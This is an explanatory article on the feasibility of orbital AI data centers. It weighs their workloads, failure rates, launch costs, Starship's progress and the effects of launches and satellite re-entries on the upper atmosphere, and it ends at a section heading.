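*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a single long satellite made of panels that each combine solar cells, chips and a radiator. Copper wires rather than lasers would connect the chips, carrying 800 gigabits per second between panels half a meter apart, and heat would travel only a short distance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect orbital computers to move toward similar combined designs eventually.

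### Work that suits a satellite

Orbital data centers are best suited to jobs that fit in one rack and need little data from outside. Inference on text meets both conditions, and Nvidia names it as one of Kyber Galaxy's two main uses. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit is never directly above a user at noon on the equator, so the signal might have to travel a quarter of the way around the Earth. That would add about 75 milliseconds to the round trip. A person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer wouldn't notice the delay, but it would matter for a fast-paced game or a robot.

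Some training work could also be done on satellites. Developers often have a model attempt many problems and then train it on its best attempts. Separate satellites could generate the attempts and send back the results, while a data center on the ground updated the model. The satellites would have to download the new version regularly, which would take a few minutes at 100 gigabits per second.

The second use Nvidia names is analyzing images and other data from satellites. Because this data starts in space, a computer in orbit can reduce how much has to be sent to the ground. GeekRadar gives the example of a satellite that photographs a flood and sends down the most useful part of the picture first. The European Space Agency's Φsat-2 satellite already identifies images obscured by clouds. This use is sensible, but it is hard to see how it could need a million racks.

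Bitcoin mining needs even less communication than chatbots do, and Starcloud plans to try it. HardverFokusz's *Bitcoin-bányász műholdat indít a Starcloud* (2026) reported that the company's second satellite would carry mining chips along with GPUs. Starcloud's Philip Johnston said that mining chips cost about a thirtieth as much per kilowatt as Nvidia's B200 GPUs, so losing one in orbit would matter less. The company's own page for the mission did not mention mining.

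Training the largest models from scratch is the clearest example of work poorly suited to orbit, because it would take thousands of satellites linked at speeds reached only in laboratories and ground data centers. Jobs that begin with huge datasets on the ground are also awkward, because the data has to be sent up first. NASA's TBIRD experiment sent 200 gigabits per second by laser between low orbit and the ground in 2023, the fastest such link Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite. But clouds can block a laser, so an operator would need several ground stations or a slower radio link as backup.

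Software would have to account for conditions that hardly change in an ordinary data center. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) argues that the programs that assign work to chips will need to know each satellite's physical state and orbit. Before starting a long job, for example, an operator would want to know whether the satellite was about to enter the Earth's shadow or lose a link.

### Failure without repair

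On the ground, technicians replace failed chips by hand, which is cheap and fairly simple. In orbit, the simplest alternative is to launch spares, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest. The number of spares depends heavily on the failure rate. If 5% of the working chips failed each year, 77% would be left after five years, and an operator that wanted full capacity at the end would have to launch 29% more chips than it needed. If 10% failed each year, 59% would be left, and the operator would have to launch 69% more.

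These rates are illustrative. Heavy testing before launch, which SpaceX plans, would catch chips with manufacturing defects that show up early. It would help less with slow wear from heat or solder joints that crack as the satellite warms and cools.

Failures in a satellite's shared parts pose a greater risk than failures of individual chips. When one of 72 GPUs fails, the satellite loses 1.4% of its computing capacity. A coolant leak or a jammed solar panel could disable all 72 at once. SpaceX could move customers' requests to another satellite within seconds, so losing a satellite would do little harm to a large inference service. But a training run spread over many satellites would have to stop, go back to its last saved copy and continue without the lost chips.

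### Demonstrations so far and in preparation

Computers have worked in orbit for decades, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise began running ordinary commercial servers on the International Space Station in 2017. But servers there rely on the station's air, cooling and crew. Starcloud's first satellite, which carried a single H100, came closer to an orbital data center. It launched on a SpaceX rocket on November 2, 2025, and was about the size and weight of a dorm-room refrigerator, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. The satellite ran Gemma, a Google model smaller than Gemini, and sent the model's responses back to Earth.

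Starcloud also used the satellite to train NanoGPT, a very small language model, on the works of Shakespeare, Parameter reported. Oxford Sparks' *Researchers successfully train a machine learning model in outer space* describes how a University of Oxford team had already trained a model aboard a satellite to detect clouds in images. The researchers had trained most of the system on the ground, including the part that compressed each image into 128 numbers, so they only had to train a tiny model in orbit.

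An H100 uses at most about 700 watts, so Starcloud tested less than 1% of the power and heat that AI1 would have to handle. With only one chip, it also didn't test links between chips. The flight is good evidence that an unmodified AI chip can survive launch and do useful work in orbit, but weak evidence about cooling a full rack.

American companies have announced several larger tests:

| Mission | Computing hardware | Status or target date |
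|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | One H100 | Launched November 2, 2025 |
| Starcloud-2 | Several H100s and newer Blackwell chips | Planned for October 2026, then for "2026" as of late September |
| Project Suncatcher prototypes | Google TPUs on two satellites | Early 2027, according to Google in November 2025 |
| Kyber Galaxy | 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs | 2027 |
| AI1 production | 120 kW of computing per satellite | As soon as late 2027 |

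Two American startups, Aetherflux and Lonestar Data Holdings, are also working on orbital data centers, according to Parameter. Blue Origin did not give the FCC a date for testing Project Sunrise.

Kyber Galaxy will be the most informative of these missions if it flies at full size. Nvidia projects up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite (3.6 billion billion calculations a second), using a low-precision number format. This is a peak figure, and a satellite that reached it briefly but then had to slow down to cool off could still be a poor data center. GeekRadar suggests measuring the time between taking a picture in orbit and getting a useful answer on the ground. That would be a good test for satellite imagery, but a customer for AI computing would care more about how much work the satellite completed month after month.

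One AI1 could settle most of the argument about inference by running customers' work at an average of 120 kilowatts for at least a year. In that time, the satellite would go through a season of passing through Earth's shadow, and weak parts would have time to fail. SpaceX would have to publish how much computing the satellite delivered, how long it was slowed or shut down, and how many chips it lost. These results would replace most of the estimates with measurements, though even a very good first year would leave performance in the fifth year uncertain.

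Training large models in orbit requires a separate test. Google's two prototypes can show whether a fast laser link works between moving satellites, which would be an advance on laboratory tests. To show that orbit is suitable for training, Google or SpaceX would need to fly a cluster of satellites and train one model across all of them at close to the speed the same chips reach on the ground.

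## Would computing in orbit be cheaper?

At today's launch prices, computing in orbit would cost far more than computing on the ground. If SpaceX's Starship rocket cuts those prices by about 95%, launching a satellite would cost roughly as much as the electricity it saves. Whether orbit is cheaper would then depend mostly on what the satellite costs to build, which SpaceX has not published.

### What orbit could save

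*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center on Earth at $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to run. Electricity accounts for $0.6 billion of that yearly cost, or $600 per kilowatt. If the chips last five years and everything else lasts 15, electricity makes up 8% to 12% of the total yearly cost, including construction. Free solar power in orbit would therefore cut the cost of computing by about a tenth.

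Electricity makes up a larger share of a data center's cost where power is expensive. In their paper for Google, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the cost of power for American data centers at $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year. At the top of that range, which assumes a price of 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would make up 30% to 40% of the cost, but a company that can choose its site has little reason to pay that much. Electricity's share is smaller when chips are expensive. Van Berkel puts the computing hardware at $12 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, which is probably too low now that memory prices have risen about tenfold.

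A satellite also replaces a data center's building, cooling system and electrical equipment. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, puts their cost at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. That is much more than five years of electricity, but a building outlasts several satellites, so only part of its cost counts against each one. Combining these figures gives a rough total for everything except the chips:

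| Ground cost | Dollars per kilowatt per year |
|---|---|
| Building, electrical and cooling equipment, spread over 15 years | 670–2,670 |
| Electricity | 570–3,000 |
| Labor, maintenance and taxes | About 300 |
| **Total** | **About 1,500–6,000** |

SpaceX's AI1 satellite would supply an average of 120 kilowatts to its computers. Over five years, the same capacity on the ground would cost $0.9 million to $3.6 million, not counting chips. To be cheaper, SpaceX would have to build, launch and run the satellite, also not counting chips, for less than that. Charging 10% interest on both the orbital and ground costs raises the range only slightly, to $1.0 million to $3.9 million.

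### What a launch costs per kilowatt

The launch cost of orbital computing depends on three numbers:

yearly launch cost per kilowatt = (price per kilogram × kilograms per kilowatt) ÷ working life in years

The table assumes a five-year life. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put today's launch price at $3,600 per kilogram, based on a Falcon 9 with a reused booster, and say orbit might become competitive at $200. SpaceX's target is $185 or less.

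| Satellite mass per kilowatt | At $3,600 per kg | At $200 per kg | At $185 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk's target) | $7,200 | $400 | $370 |
| 14.3 kg (AI1, from SpaceX's 70 kilowatts per ton) | $10,300 | $570 | $530 |
| 25 kg (AI1, from the 3 tons SpaceX gave the FCC) | $18,000 | $1,000 | $925 |
| 40 kg (Turyshev's estimate) | $28,800 | $1,600 | $1,480 |

At today's launch price, launching even the lightest of these satellites would cost more than the total cost of the most expensive ground site in the first table. At $200 per kilogram, launch would cost about as much as electricity does on the ground. Going from $200 to SpaceX's target would make hardly any difference.

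The launch price matters most for now, because it has to fall 18-fold, while the estimates of mass differ only fourfold. Once a launch costs $200 per kilogram, the cost of manufacturing the satellite matters more. A three-ton AI1 would then cost $600,000 to launch. That would leave $0.3 million to $3 million, or about $100 to $1,000 per kilogram, for its solar panels, radiators, lasers and everything else except the chips.

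A heavier satellite costs more to build and launch because it needs more material and more rocket capacity. Turyshev calls mass per kilowatt the central economic variable. He calculates that at 40 kg per kilowatt, cutting the combined cost of building and launching by $100 per kilogram saves $4,000 per kilowatt.

### Failures and old chips

Chips cost the same to buy wherever they run, but an operator may get less work out of them in orbit. Turyshev estimates that if 10% of the surviving satellites failed each year and nobody could repair them, the constellation would deliver about 79% of its full output over five years, so each unit of computing would cost 27% more. A 20% failure rate would raise the cost by 58%.

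Those losses could easily cancel the savings on electricity. At van Berkel's prices, the chips cost $12,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt, so a 27% loss comes to about $3,200 to $5,400, compared with $3,000 for five years of electricity at $600 a year. Ground operators lose chips too, but they can replace them.

Nobody knows what AI1's failure rate will be. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Scientific American that the AI satellites look larger and more complicated than Starlinks, and that their cooling systems add more ways to fail. SpaceX's experience with thousands of Starlinks should help with the parts the two designs share.

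Turyshev also calculates that if chips on the ground became 20% more efficient each year and 10% of satellites failed, the combined penalty from obsolescence and failures would be 93%. This overstates the disadvantage of orbit, because a chip installed on the ground on the same day would become just as outdated. Orbit does add a delay before launch, and an operator can't put new chips into an old satellite, whereas the owner of a data center can replace the chips and keep the building and its power connection.

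SpaceX describes the opposite problem in its prospectus. It expects satellites to wear out before the computers inside them, which would force it to discard chips that still work. The loss would depend on how much a five-year-old chip is worth.

### Published estimates and why they differ

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reach the most encouraging conclusion about launch costs. They compare the cost of launching a kilowatt of satellite power capacity with the cost of supplying a kilowatt on the ground. Launching a Starlink V2 Mini costs $14,700 per kilowatt per year at today's launch price. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost $810, which is within their range for electricity on the ground. They leave out the cost of building the satellite and the cost of buildings on the ground, and say they did not intend a full study of economic feasibility.

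They estimate in two ways whether launch prices could fall that far by the mid-2030s. The first extends a trend in which SpaceX's price falls by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubles. They start with Falcon Heavy, at $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tons launched. On that trend, the price would reach $200 after another 370,000 tons, or about 1,800 flights of a Starship that carries 200 tons. SpaceX designed the current version to carry 100 tons, which would double the number of flights.

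Prices have not followed that curve so far. SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tons by March 2026, which should have brought the price down to about $700 per kilogram, yet the same paper gives $3,600 for Falcon 9. SpaceX's costs have probably fallen further than its prices, since it has had little competition. Starship's price will be a better test of the curve.

The paper's second method adds up the costs of a planned 200-ton Starship. If SpaceX threw the rocket away after one flight, it would spend about $460 per kilogram. If it reused every part 100 times, the cost would fall below $15, or to $38 if refurbishment were much more expensive than for Falcon 9. Fuel alone costs about $8 per kilogram.

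These are SpaceX's own costs, and other companies would pay whatever it charged. Orbital computing could therefore become cheap for SpaceX but stay expensive for Starcloud, or for Google if it bought launches from SpaceX.

Van Berkel also finds launch costs manageable. At $200 per kilogram and Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per ton, launching a gigawatt of capacity would cost $2 billion, compared with $35 billion or more for a data center on the ground. But he gives no price for the satellites themselves, and he relies on Musk's figure for their mass. He concludes that inference may be feasible in orbit but that training the largest models there is unlikely to be competitive.

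Turyshev includes the cost of building satellites and is much more pessimistic. He calculates that the solar panels, batteries and radiators for a one-megawatt system would weigh about 29 kg per kilowatt, or 34 to 59 kg with the rest of the spacecraft included. At 40 kg per kilowatt, an operator could spend only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching combined. Falcon 9's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that. He thinks the first viable uses will be processing data collected in space and adding computers to communications satellites.

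Much of the disagreement is about mass. If AI1 really weighs 14.3 kg per kilowatt, Turyshev's method allows $700 to $2,800 per kilogram, which looks achievable with a cheap Starship. At 25 kg per kilowatt, it allows $400 to $1,600. SpaceX could well do better than Turyshev assumes, because his figures are general estimates and AI1 is designed for mass production. But his basic comparison favors orbit, because it compares the full price of a long-lived building with that of a shorter-lived satellite.

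*Deep Tech to Space* (2026) provides a public spreadsheet for estimating these costs, with more than 50 technology trends that users can change, including launch prices and battery weights. Its examples range from €97 to €21,606 per watt. Even the lowest is about twice the cost of an advanced AI data center on the ground, including its chips.

None of these works shows that computing in orbit is cheaper today. Musk has the most optimistic forecast, and he has not published the costs behind it.

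### Satellites that pay without being cheaper

A satellite could make money even if the same computing cost less on the ground. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, or roughly $46,000 per GPU per year. At that rate, the 72 GPUs in an AI1 would earn $3.3 million a year. Five years of that income would exceed the $10.8 million cost of launching a three-ton satellite at today's Falcon 9 price. But SpaceX would also have to pay for the chips and the satellite, and rents usually fall as chips age.

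The same 72 GPUs would earn at least as much on the ground and cost less. At today's prices, putting them in orbit makes sense only if they would otherwise sit unplugged. As long as chips are scarcer than places to plug them in, a company has little reason to launch them.

### How many flights a million satellites would take

Cheap launches depend on frequent flights, and a constellation of a million satellites would need many. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year to keep the constellation at full size. With Starship carrying 100 tons per flight, that would take 2,000 flights a year for every ton a satellite weighs.

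| Satellite mass | Replacement mass per year | Starship flights per year | Flights per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ton | 200,000 tons | 2,000 | 5–6 |
| 1.7 tons (AI1 at 70 kilowatts per ton) | 340,000 tons | 3,400 | 9 |
| 3 tons (SpaceX's figure for the FCC) | 600,000 tons | 6,000 | 16 |

SpaceX made 170 launches in 2025 and put 2,213 tons into orbit. Replacing a million three-ton satellites every five years would require about 270 times as much mass each year. At $200 per kilogram, those launches would cost $120 billion a year.

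The chips would cost more than the launches. At 120 kilowatts per satellite, replacing 200,000 satellites a year would require 24 gigawatts of new chips, which would cost $290 billion to $480 billion at van Berkel's prices. Those chips would use nearly all of the world's current memory supply for AI.

Amazon Leo based its claim that deployment would take "centuries" on the launch rate in 2025, when launch companies worldwide put a record 4,526 satellites into orbit. At that rate, launching a million would take more than 220 years, even if every rocket carried nothing else. Amazon also calculated that the 200,000 yearly replacements would be 44 times the 2025 total.

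Amazon's two calculations aren't fully consistent. If satellites last five years and the world launches 4,526 a year, the 2025 rate, the constellation would stop growing at about 22,600 satellites because old ones would leave orbit as fast as new ones arrived. SpaceX would never finish at that rate. But the launch rate is the weak part of Amazon's argument, since SpaceX doesn't plan to rely on 2025's rockets. Amazon acknowledged that an "unprecedented increase" in launch capacity would change the result.

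At the FCC, SpaceX replied that Amazon had contradicted itself. SpaceX answers more directly in its prospectus, saying that a fully reusable Starship could make the thousands of launches a year that the company's plans require.

The mass SpaceX launched rose from 1,210 tons in 2023 to 1,699 in 2024 and 2,213 in 2025, an increase of 30% in 2025. If it kept growing by 30% a year, SpaceX could sustain a million satellites in the mid-2040s, or by about 2033 if it doubled every year. No company has kept up either growth rate from such a high starting point.

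### Starship's record so far

Starship has improved quickly in 2026, but SpaceX has not yet shown that it can reuse the whole rocket. The 12th test flight, on May 22, was the first with the current version. One of the booster's 33 engines shut down early during the climb, and others failed to run properly when the booster tried to fly back, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then required SpaceX to investigate before flying again.

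Starship first reached orbit on September 28, on its 14th test flight, and deployed 26 of SpaceX's new Starlink V3 satellites. SpaceX cut the mission short because an engine shut down early during the ascent. The 15th flight took off on November 13 and deployed another 26, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). Van Berkel lists each V3 at two tons, so each flight carried about 52 tons, half of what SpaceX designed the rocket to lift.

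On November 14, the launch tower's arms caught Starship's upper stage for the first time as it returned from orbit, according to PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026). This was a major step because the upper stage must survive the heat of re-entry, and Falcon 9 discards its upper stage on every flight.

SpaceX had planned to catch the booster on the same flight but diverted it into the Gulf of Mexico. *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' landing catch* attributes the decision to a guidance issue. SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier test flights, according to *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (Boyle, 2026). It has therefore recovered both the booster and the upper stage, though never on the same flight. The next steps are to refly a recovered upper stage and to do it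 with little repair work, since a rocket that needs months of refurbishment wouldn't be cheap.

Falcon 9 is a rough guide to how long this could take. SpaceX first landed a Falcon booster in December 2015, was reusing boosters routinely by 2017, and reached 170 launches a year in 2025. If Starship followed the same path, it would make about 170 flights a year around 2036. If every flight carried a full load of AI satellites, that rate would sustain 28,000 to 50,000 of them, or 3% to 5% of a million. SpaceX may move faster this time because it has far more money and experience than it had in 2015, but Starship is harder to reuse than Falcon 9.

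### What SpaceX tells investors

Musk called orbital data centers a "no-brainer" at Davos in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. By April, SpaceX had warned in a confidential draft of its prospectus that they might never be commercially viable, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

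The June version of the prospectus contains more specific warnings, the most important being that "AI compute satellites at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling." Without it, SpaceX still expects to launch some early AI satellites, but more slowly and at higher cost. A standard legal warning wouldn't need to name that condition, so it probably reflects SpaceX's own cost estimates.

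SpaceX warned that it might be "difficult or impossible" to say when it could launch 100 gigawatts a year. It would need far more AI chips than it can currently get, and it hopes to make its own at Terafab, a planned factory project with Tesla and Intel. It would also need more launch sites, more fuel plants, and FAA approval for frequent flights. SpaceX usually doesn't insure its satellites or rockets, so it would bear the whole cost of a failed launch.

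These warnings don't directly contradict Musk's forecast that orbit will be the cheapest place for computing within two to three years, because a project can be both promising and risky. His other prediction, that orbit would hold more AI capacity than Earth within five years, looks much less likely. AI data centers on the ground had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Matching that in orbit would take 4,300 to 7,500 full Starship flights by early 2031, and capacity on the ground is still growing.

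### Blue Origin and New Glenn

Blue Origin is further than SpaceX from launching cheaply and often. Its New Glenn rocket had flown twice by January 2026. In early June, the company promised to resume flights by the end of the year, according to a headline in Spaceflight Now.

If its 51,600 satellites also lasted five years, Blue Origin would have to replace about 10,300 a year. The company has not disclosed their mass. Even with the 70-ton payload that Blue Origin described to the FCC, New Glenn would have to fly about 150 times a year for each ton that a satellite weighs. If the satellites were as heavy as SpaceX's, the rocket would have to fly about 440 times a year, more than once a day.

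New Glenn reuses its booster but not its upper stage, so Blue Origin has to build a new upper stage for every flight. If SpaceX is right that AI satellites need a fully reusable rocket to be economically compelling, the current New Glenn would not be enough. Blue Origin promised the FCC that Project Sunrise would lower the cost of computing, but it has published neither a launch price nor a satellite cost to support that claim.

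### Prices and flight rates that would settle it

The most useful number would be the full cost of a working 120-kilowatt satellite in orbit, excluding its chips. If SpaceX could deliver one for less than about $0.9 million and it lasted five years, computing in orbit would be cheaper than at even low-cost sites on the ground. Above $3.6 million, it would be more expensive than at even high-cost sites. Between those figures, the answer would depend on local power and construction prices and on how many chips failed.

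A launch price of $200 per kilogram would make the lower figure conceivable. At $1,000 per kilogram, launching an AI1 would cost $1.7 million to $3 million, depending on which of SpaceX's mass figures is right. Orbital data centers could then compete only with the most expensive ground sites, and only if SpaceX built the satellites very cheaply.

Musk's prediction about cost doesn't require a million satellites. In a year with 180 Starship flights, SpaceX could add about 0.7 to 1.3 gigawatts of computing in orbit. That might be enough to show whether each satellite was cheaper than the same capacity on the ground, but it would be a small part of the AI industry's computing capacity. Matching the 13 gigawatts SpaceX wants to add on the ground in 2027 would take between 1,900 and 3,300 Starship flights in a year.

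## Would moving data centers to orbit help the environment?

SpaceX told the FCC in March that orbital data centers were "the most environmentally responsible choice to meet surging AI demand". It said it had studied the question extensively but gave no figures. Orbital computing could well cut carbon emissions if it replaced gas-powered data centers. It would also put soot, nitrogen oxides and metal particles into the upper atmosphere, probably in larger amounts than anyone has modeled.

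### What belongs on each side

| | Avoided on the ground | Added by orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | Power plants, buildings, cooling equipment | Rocket fuel, rockets, satellites |
| Air pollution | Exhaust from gas turbines, often near homes | Soot, water vapor and nitrogen oxides at high altitude |
| Water | Evaporative cooling | Little |
| Waste | Old equipment, some of it recyclable | Satellites that burn up or stay in space |
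| Chips | Manufacturing | The same manufacturing, plus spares |

Moving data centers to orbit could avoid a large amount of carbon emissions and water use on the ground. A million AI1 satellites, each supplying 120 kilowatts, would use about 1,050 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Generating that much on the ground with gas plants that emit half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour would release about 525 million tons, or 1.4% of the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions. Evaporative cooling for the same computers could take up to 1.1 billion gallons of water a day.

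The clearest benefit may be less local air pollution. Solar-powered satellites have no exhaust, whereas gas turbines like those at SpaceX's Colossus campus release nitrogen oxides, which irritate people's lungs and help form smog.

Moving data centers to orbit would have little effect on the environmental impact of making chips, because a processor takes the same energy and chemicals to make wherever it is used. The exception is that an operator would need extra chips to launch as spares for those that fail.

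### What launches do to the upper atmosphere

*Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (Ohs, Stock and colleagues, 2025) lists Starship's fuel as 1,030 tons of liquid methane, which produces about 2,800 tons of carbon dioxide when it burns. Maintaining a million three-ton satellites would take 6,000 flights a year, which would add 17 million tons of carbon dioxide, less than 0.05% of the world's annual emissions. The other pollutants in the exhaust are more worrying, because rockets release them all the way up and their effects depend on altitude.

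Soot, or black carbon, forms when a carbon-based fuel doesn't burn completely. Near the ground, rain washes it out of the air within weeks. The stratosphere, about 12 to 50 km up, has no rain, and soot can stay there for about three years, according to Pultarova (2026), in *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit*. There it absorbs both direct sunlight and light reflected by the clouds below. For both reasons, soot from satellite launches has about 540 times the climate effect of soot from ships, cars and power plants, according to *SpaceX Starlink and other satellite megaconstellations are creating an 'unregulated geoengineering experiment'*.

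Rocket soot heats the air around it but also shades the ground below, and researchers don't yet know which effect is larger, according to EngineerIT's *Elon Musk is planning to build a solar data centre in space*. The figure of 540 therefore doesn't mean that soot warms the Earth's surface 540 times as much. Some scientists compare these emissions to geoengineering, the deliberate use of particles to block sunlight. In Gizmodo's *The satellite industry boom is driving an untested geoengineering experiment, scientists warn*, Eloise Marais, an atmospheric chemist at University College London (UCL), says rockets currently release far less soot than geoengineering proposals would require.

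Starship's methane burns more cleanly than Falcon 9's kerosene, but Starship burns so much more fuel that, according to Marais, each launch could produce about as much soot as a Falcon 9 launch. Starship is designed to carry several times as much cargo, so it would still produce much less soot per ton. The Space Review's *Space launch and reentry environmental concerns are real, but can be mitigated* makes a similar case for new rockets that fly more often but pollute less. But SpaceX plans so many flights that its total soot would still rise. At equal soot per launch, 6,000 Starship flights would produce about 35 times as much soot as SpaceX's 170 launches did in 2025.

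Burning methane also produces water vapor. Each Starship flight would release up to 2,300 tons of it, so 6,000 flights a year would release up to about 14 million tons, much of it in or above the stratosphere. The stratosphere is very dry, and extra water there traps heat and speeds up some of the reactions that destroy ozone. The Hunga Tonga volcano injected about 146 million tons of water into the stratosphere in 2022. SpaceX's flights would release up to a tenth of that amount every year.

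Nitrogen oxides form when hot exhaust or a re-entering spacecraft heats the air enough for its nitrogen and oxygen to combine. In the stratosphere, a nitric oxide molecule takes an oxygen atom from ozone, loses it in a second reaction and can then react with more ozone. A small amount can therefore destroy a lot of ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light.

So far, rocket launches and re-entries have done little damage to the ozone layer. In *Impact of Rocket Launch and Space Debris Air Pollutant Emissions*, Ryan, Marais and colleagues (2022) compiled the emissions from launches and re-entries in 2019 and used GEOS-Chem, a three-dimensional model of atmospheric chemistry, to estimate their effect. They estimated a 0.01% loss of stratospheric ozone worldwide, half from the chlorine emitted by solid-fuel rockets and half from the nitrogen oxides produced during re-entry.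 Starship doesn't use solid fuel, so only the nitrogen oxide loss is relevant to it.

A later model from the same group covers a decade of satellite megaconstellations (networks of hundreds or thousands of satellites), with emissions projected to 2029. According to Gizmodo, megaconstellations would cause nearly half of the space industry's climate impact by the end of the decade. Marais Research Group's *The impact of satellite megaconstellations on atmospheric composition and climate* describes the method, which combines GEOS-Chem with a second model that calculates how the pollution changes the flow of sunlight and heat.

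In November 2026, Marais and her UCL colleague Connor Barker published the first estimate for SpaceX's million satellites. They calculated that total emissions from launches and re-entries would rise to about 70 to 150 times current levels, according to The Jerusalem Post's *What environmental impacts would a million SpaceX Starmind satellites have?* *Putting One Million SpaceX Data Centers in Space* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that they assumed at least 5,000 Starship launches a year, compared with about 330 orbital launches worldwide in 2025. Their estimate for nitrogen oxides relies partly on older work about the Space Shuttle, because SpaceX hasn't published comparable data for Starship.

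That paper estimates emissions but not the harm they would do. If ozone loss rose in proportion to emissions, 150 times the nitrogen oxides in the 2019 model would destroy roughly 0.75% of stratospheric ozone. Today's loss is about 2%, mostly from chemicals that countries have since banned. The real figure for re-entries could be higher or lower than 0.75%, because re-entries had already increased between 2019 and 2025 and ozone loss may not be proportional to emissions.

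### How a satellite becomes dust

A satellite leaving low orbit hits the atmosphere at more than 7 km per second, compressing the air in front of it and heating that air to thousands of degrees. Much of the satellite's aluminum melts or vaporizes, usually more than 50 km up, and combines with oxygen to form tiny particles of aluminum oxide, or alumina. The smallest particles can take years or decades to sink through the ozone layer.

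Alumina damages ozone indirectly, by providing a surface that helps convert harmless chlorine compounds into forms that attack ozone. *Space Sustainability* (2026) lists this process, called chlorine activation, among the threats to the ozone layer's recovery. Most of the chlorine is left over from the banned chemicals. Each ton of alumina should do less harm as that chlorine disappears, but this will take decades.

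Scientists have already found spacecraft metals in the stratosphere. Instruments on a high-altitude research aircraft vaporized individual particles with a laser and identified the elements in them. About 10% of the particles contained elements characteristic of satellites and rocket bodies, according to research cited in *Global 3D rocket launch and re-entry air pollutant and CO2 emissions* (Barker, Marais and McDowell, 2024). Another team linked a plume of lithium to the re-entry of a single Falcon 9 upper stage, according to Futurism's *Crash and Burn*. These measurements show that the metal gets there and stays, but not how much harm it does.

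The best evidence about larger amounts of alumina comes from a 2025 simulation by Maloney and colleagues at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), who assumed that satellites would release 10,000 tons of it a year by 2040. In the model, the particles gathered near the poles, changed wind speeds there and warmed parts of the atmosphere above 50 km by as much as 1.5°C. Mongabay's *Rush to put AI data centers in space poses poorly understood dangers* (2026) compares that amount of re-entering material to about 150 space shuttles burning up every year.

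The sources disagree about what this would do to ozone. Mongabay reports that it could damage the ozone layer, but van Berkel quotes the study as finding "a weaker springtime ozone hole". A weaker hole is plausible because warmer air over the Antarctic would have fewer of the icy clouds on which chlorine reactions occur, but the alumina's effect on chlorine would work in the opposite direction. The net effect on ozone is therefore unsettled, even at 10,000 tons a year.

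Data center satellites would also contain far more electronics than most satellites. Mongabay notes that microchips contain several toxic substances, including the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS. Nobody has measured what a rack of processors releases when it burns up at that altitude.

Making satellites safer for people on the ground can make this pollution worse. NASA limits the chance that a re-entering object will injure or kill someone to 1 in 10,000. If 200,000 satellites came down each year at exactly that limit, they would cause an average of 20 casualties a year. SpaceX says it will design its satellites to burn up completely and steer them over oceans. Complete burn-up leaves less debris to hit anyone, but turns more of the satellite into particles and leaves nothing to recycle.

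### 550 re-entries a day

With a full constellation, SpaceX would retire about 550 three-ton satellites a day, or 200,000 a year, with a total mass of 600,000 tons. Re-entries currently put about 887 tons of material into the atmosphere each year, according to Impakter's *Data Centres in Space*. Meteoroids bring in somewhat more than 10,000 tons a year, but they contain little aluminum.

These satellites might not all burn up, because SpaceX wants to move some of the higher ones into distant orbits. *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* calculates from SpaceX's May letter that only about 40,000 a year, or 110 a day, would definitely re-enter. Whether the rest re-entered would depend on where SpaceX put them and how it disposed of them.

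The amount of alumina each satellite would leave is also uncertain. Ferreira and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a 250-kg satellite produces about 30 kg, which scales to 360 kg for a three-ton satellite. Scientists including the astronomer Samantha Lawler estimated that a million satellites could leave a million tons, or one ton each, according to Worlds of Physics' *Scientists warn mega-constellations could devastate ozone layer* (2026). The table uses both estimates.

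| Satellites burning up per year | Per day | Mass re-entering (tons) | Alumina (tons) | Compared with NOAA's 10,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 550 | 600,000 | 72,000–200,000 | 7–20 times |
| 40,000 | 110 | 120,000 | 14,000–40,000 | 1.4–4 times |

Every figure in the last column is above the amount NOAA modeled, though the lowest is close enough that the model is still a reasonable guide. At 20 times the modeled amount, the particles might clump together and sink faster, or they might change the winds that carry them, so multiplying NOAA's temperature change by 20 would be a guess.

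The satellites' mass is also very uncertain. Pultarova cites estimates of up to 7.5 tons each, two and a half times what SpaceX told the FCC. In the same article, Pultarova predicts that "tens or even hundreds of tons" of metal will re-enter every year, which must be a mistake, since 200,000 satellites of that mass would weigh 1.5 million tons in total.

SpaceX cites two European Space Agency studies that found the atmospheric effects of satellites burning up negligible compared with other human activities. The FCC relied on those studies when it approved much smaller Starlink constellations. They are good evidence about hundreds or perhaps thousands of re-entries a year, but SpaceX's proposal would lead to a thousand in two days. SpaceX also cites a government finding that rockets "presently" reduce total ozone by much less than 0.1%, but that finding likewise covers only current rocket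 activity.

### Comparing the carbon

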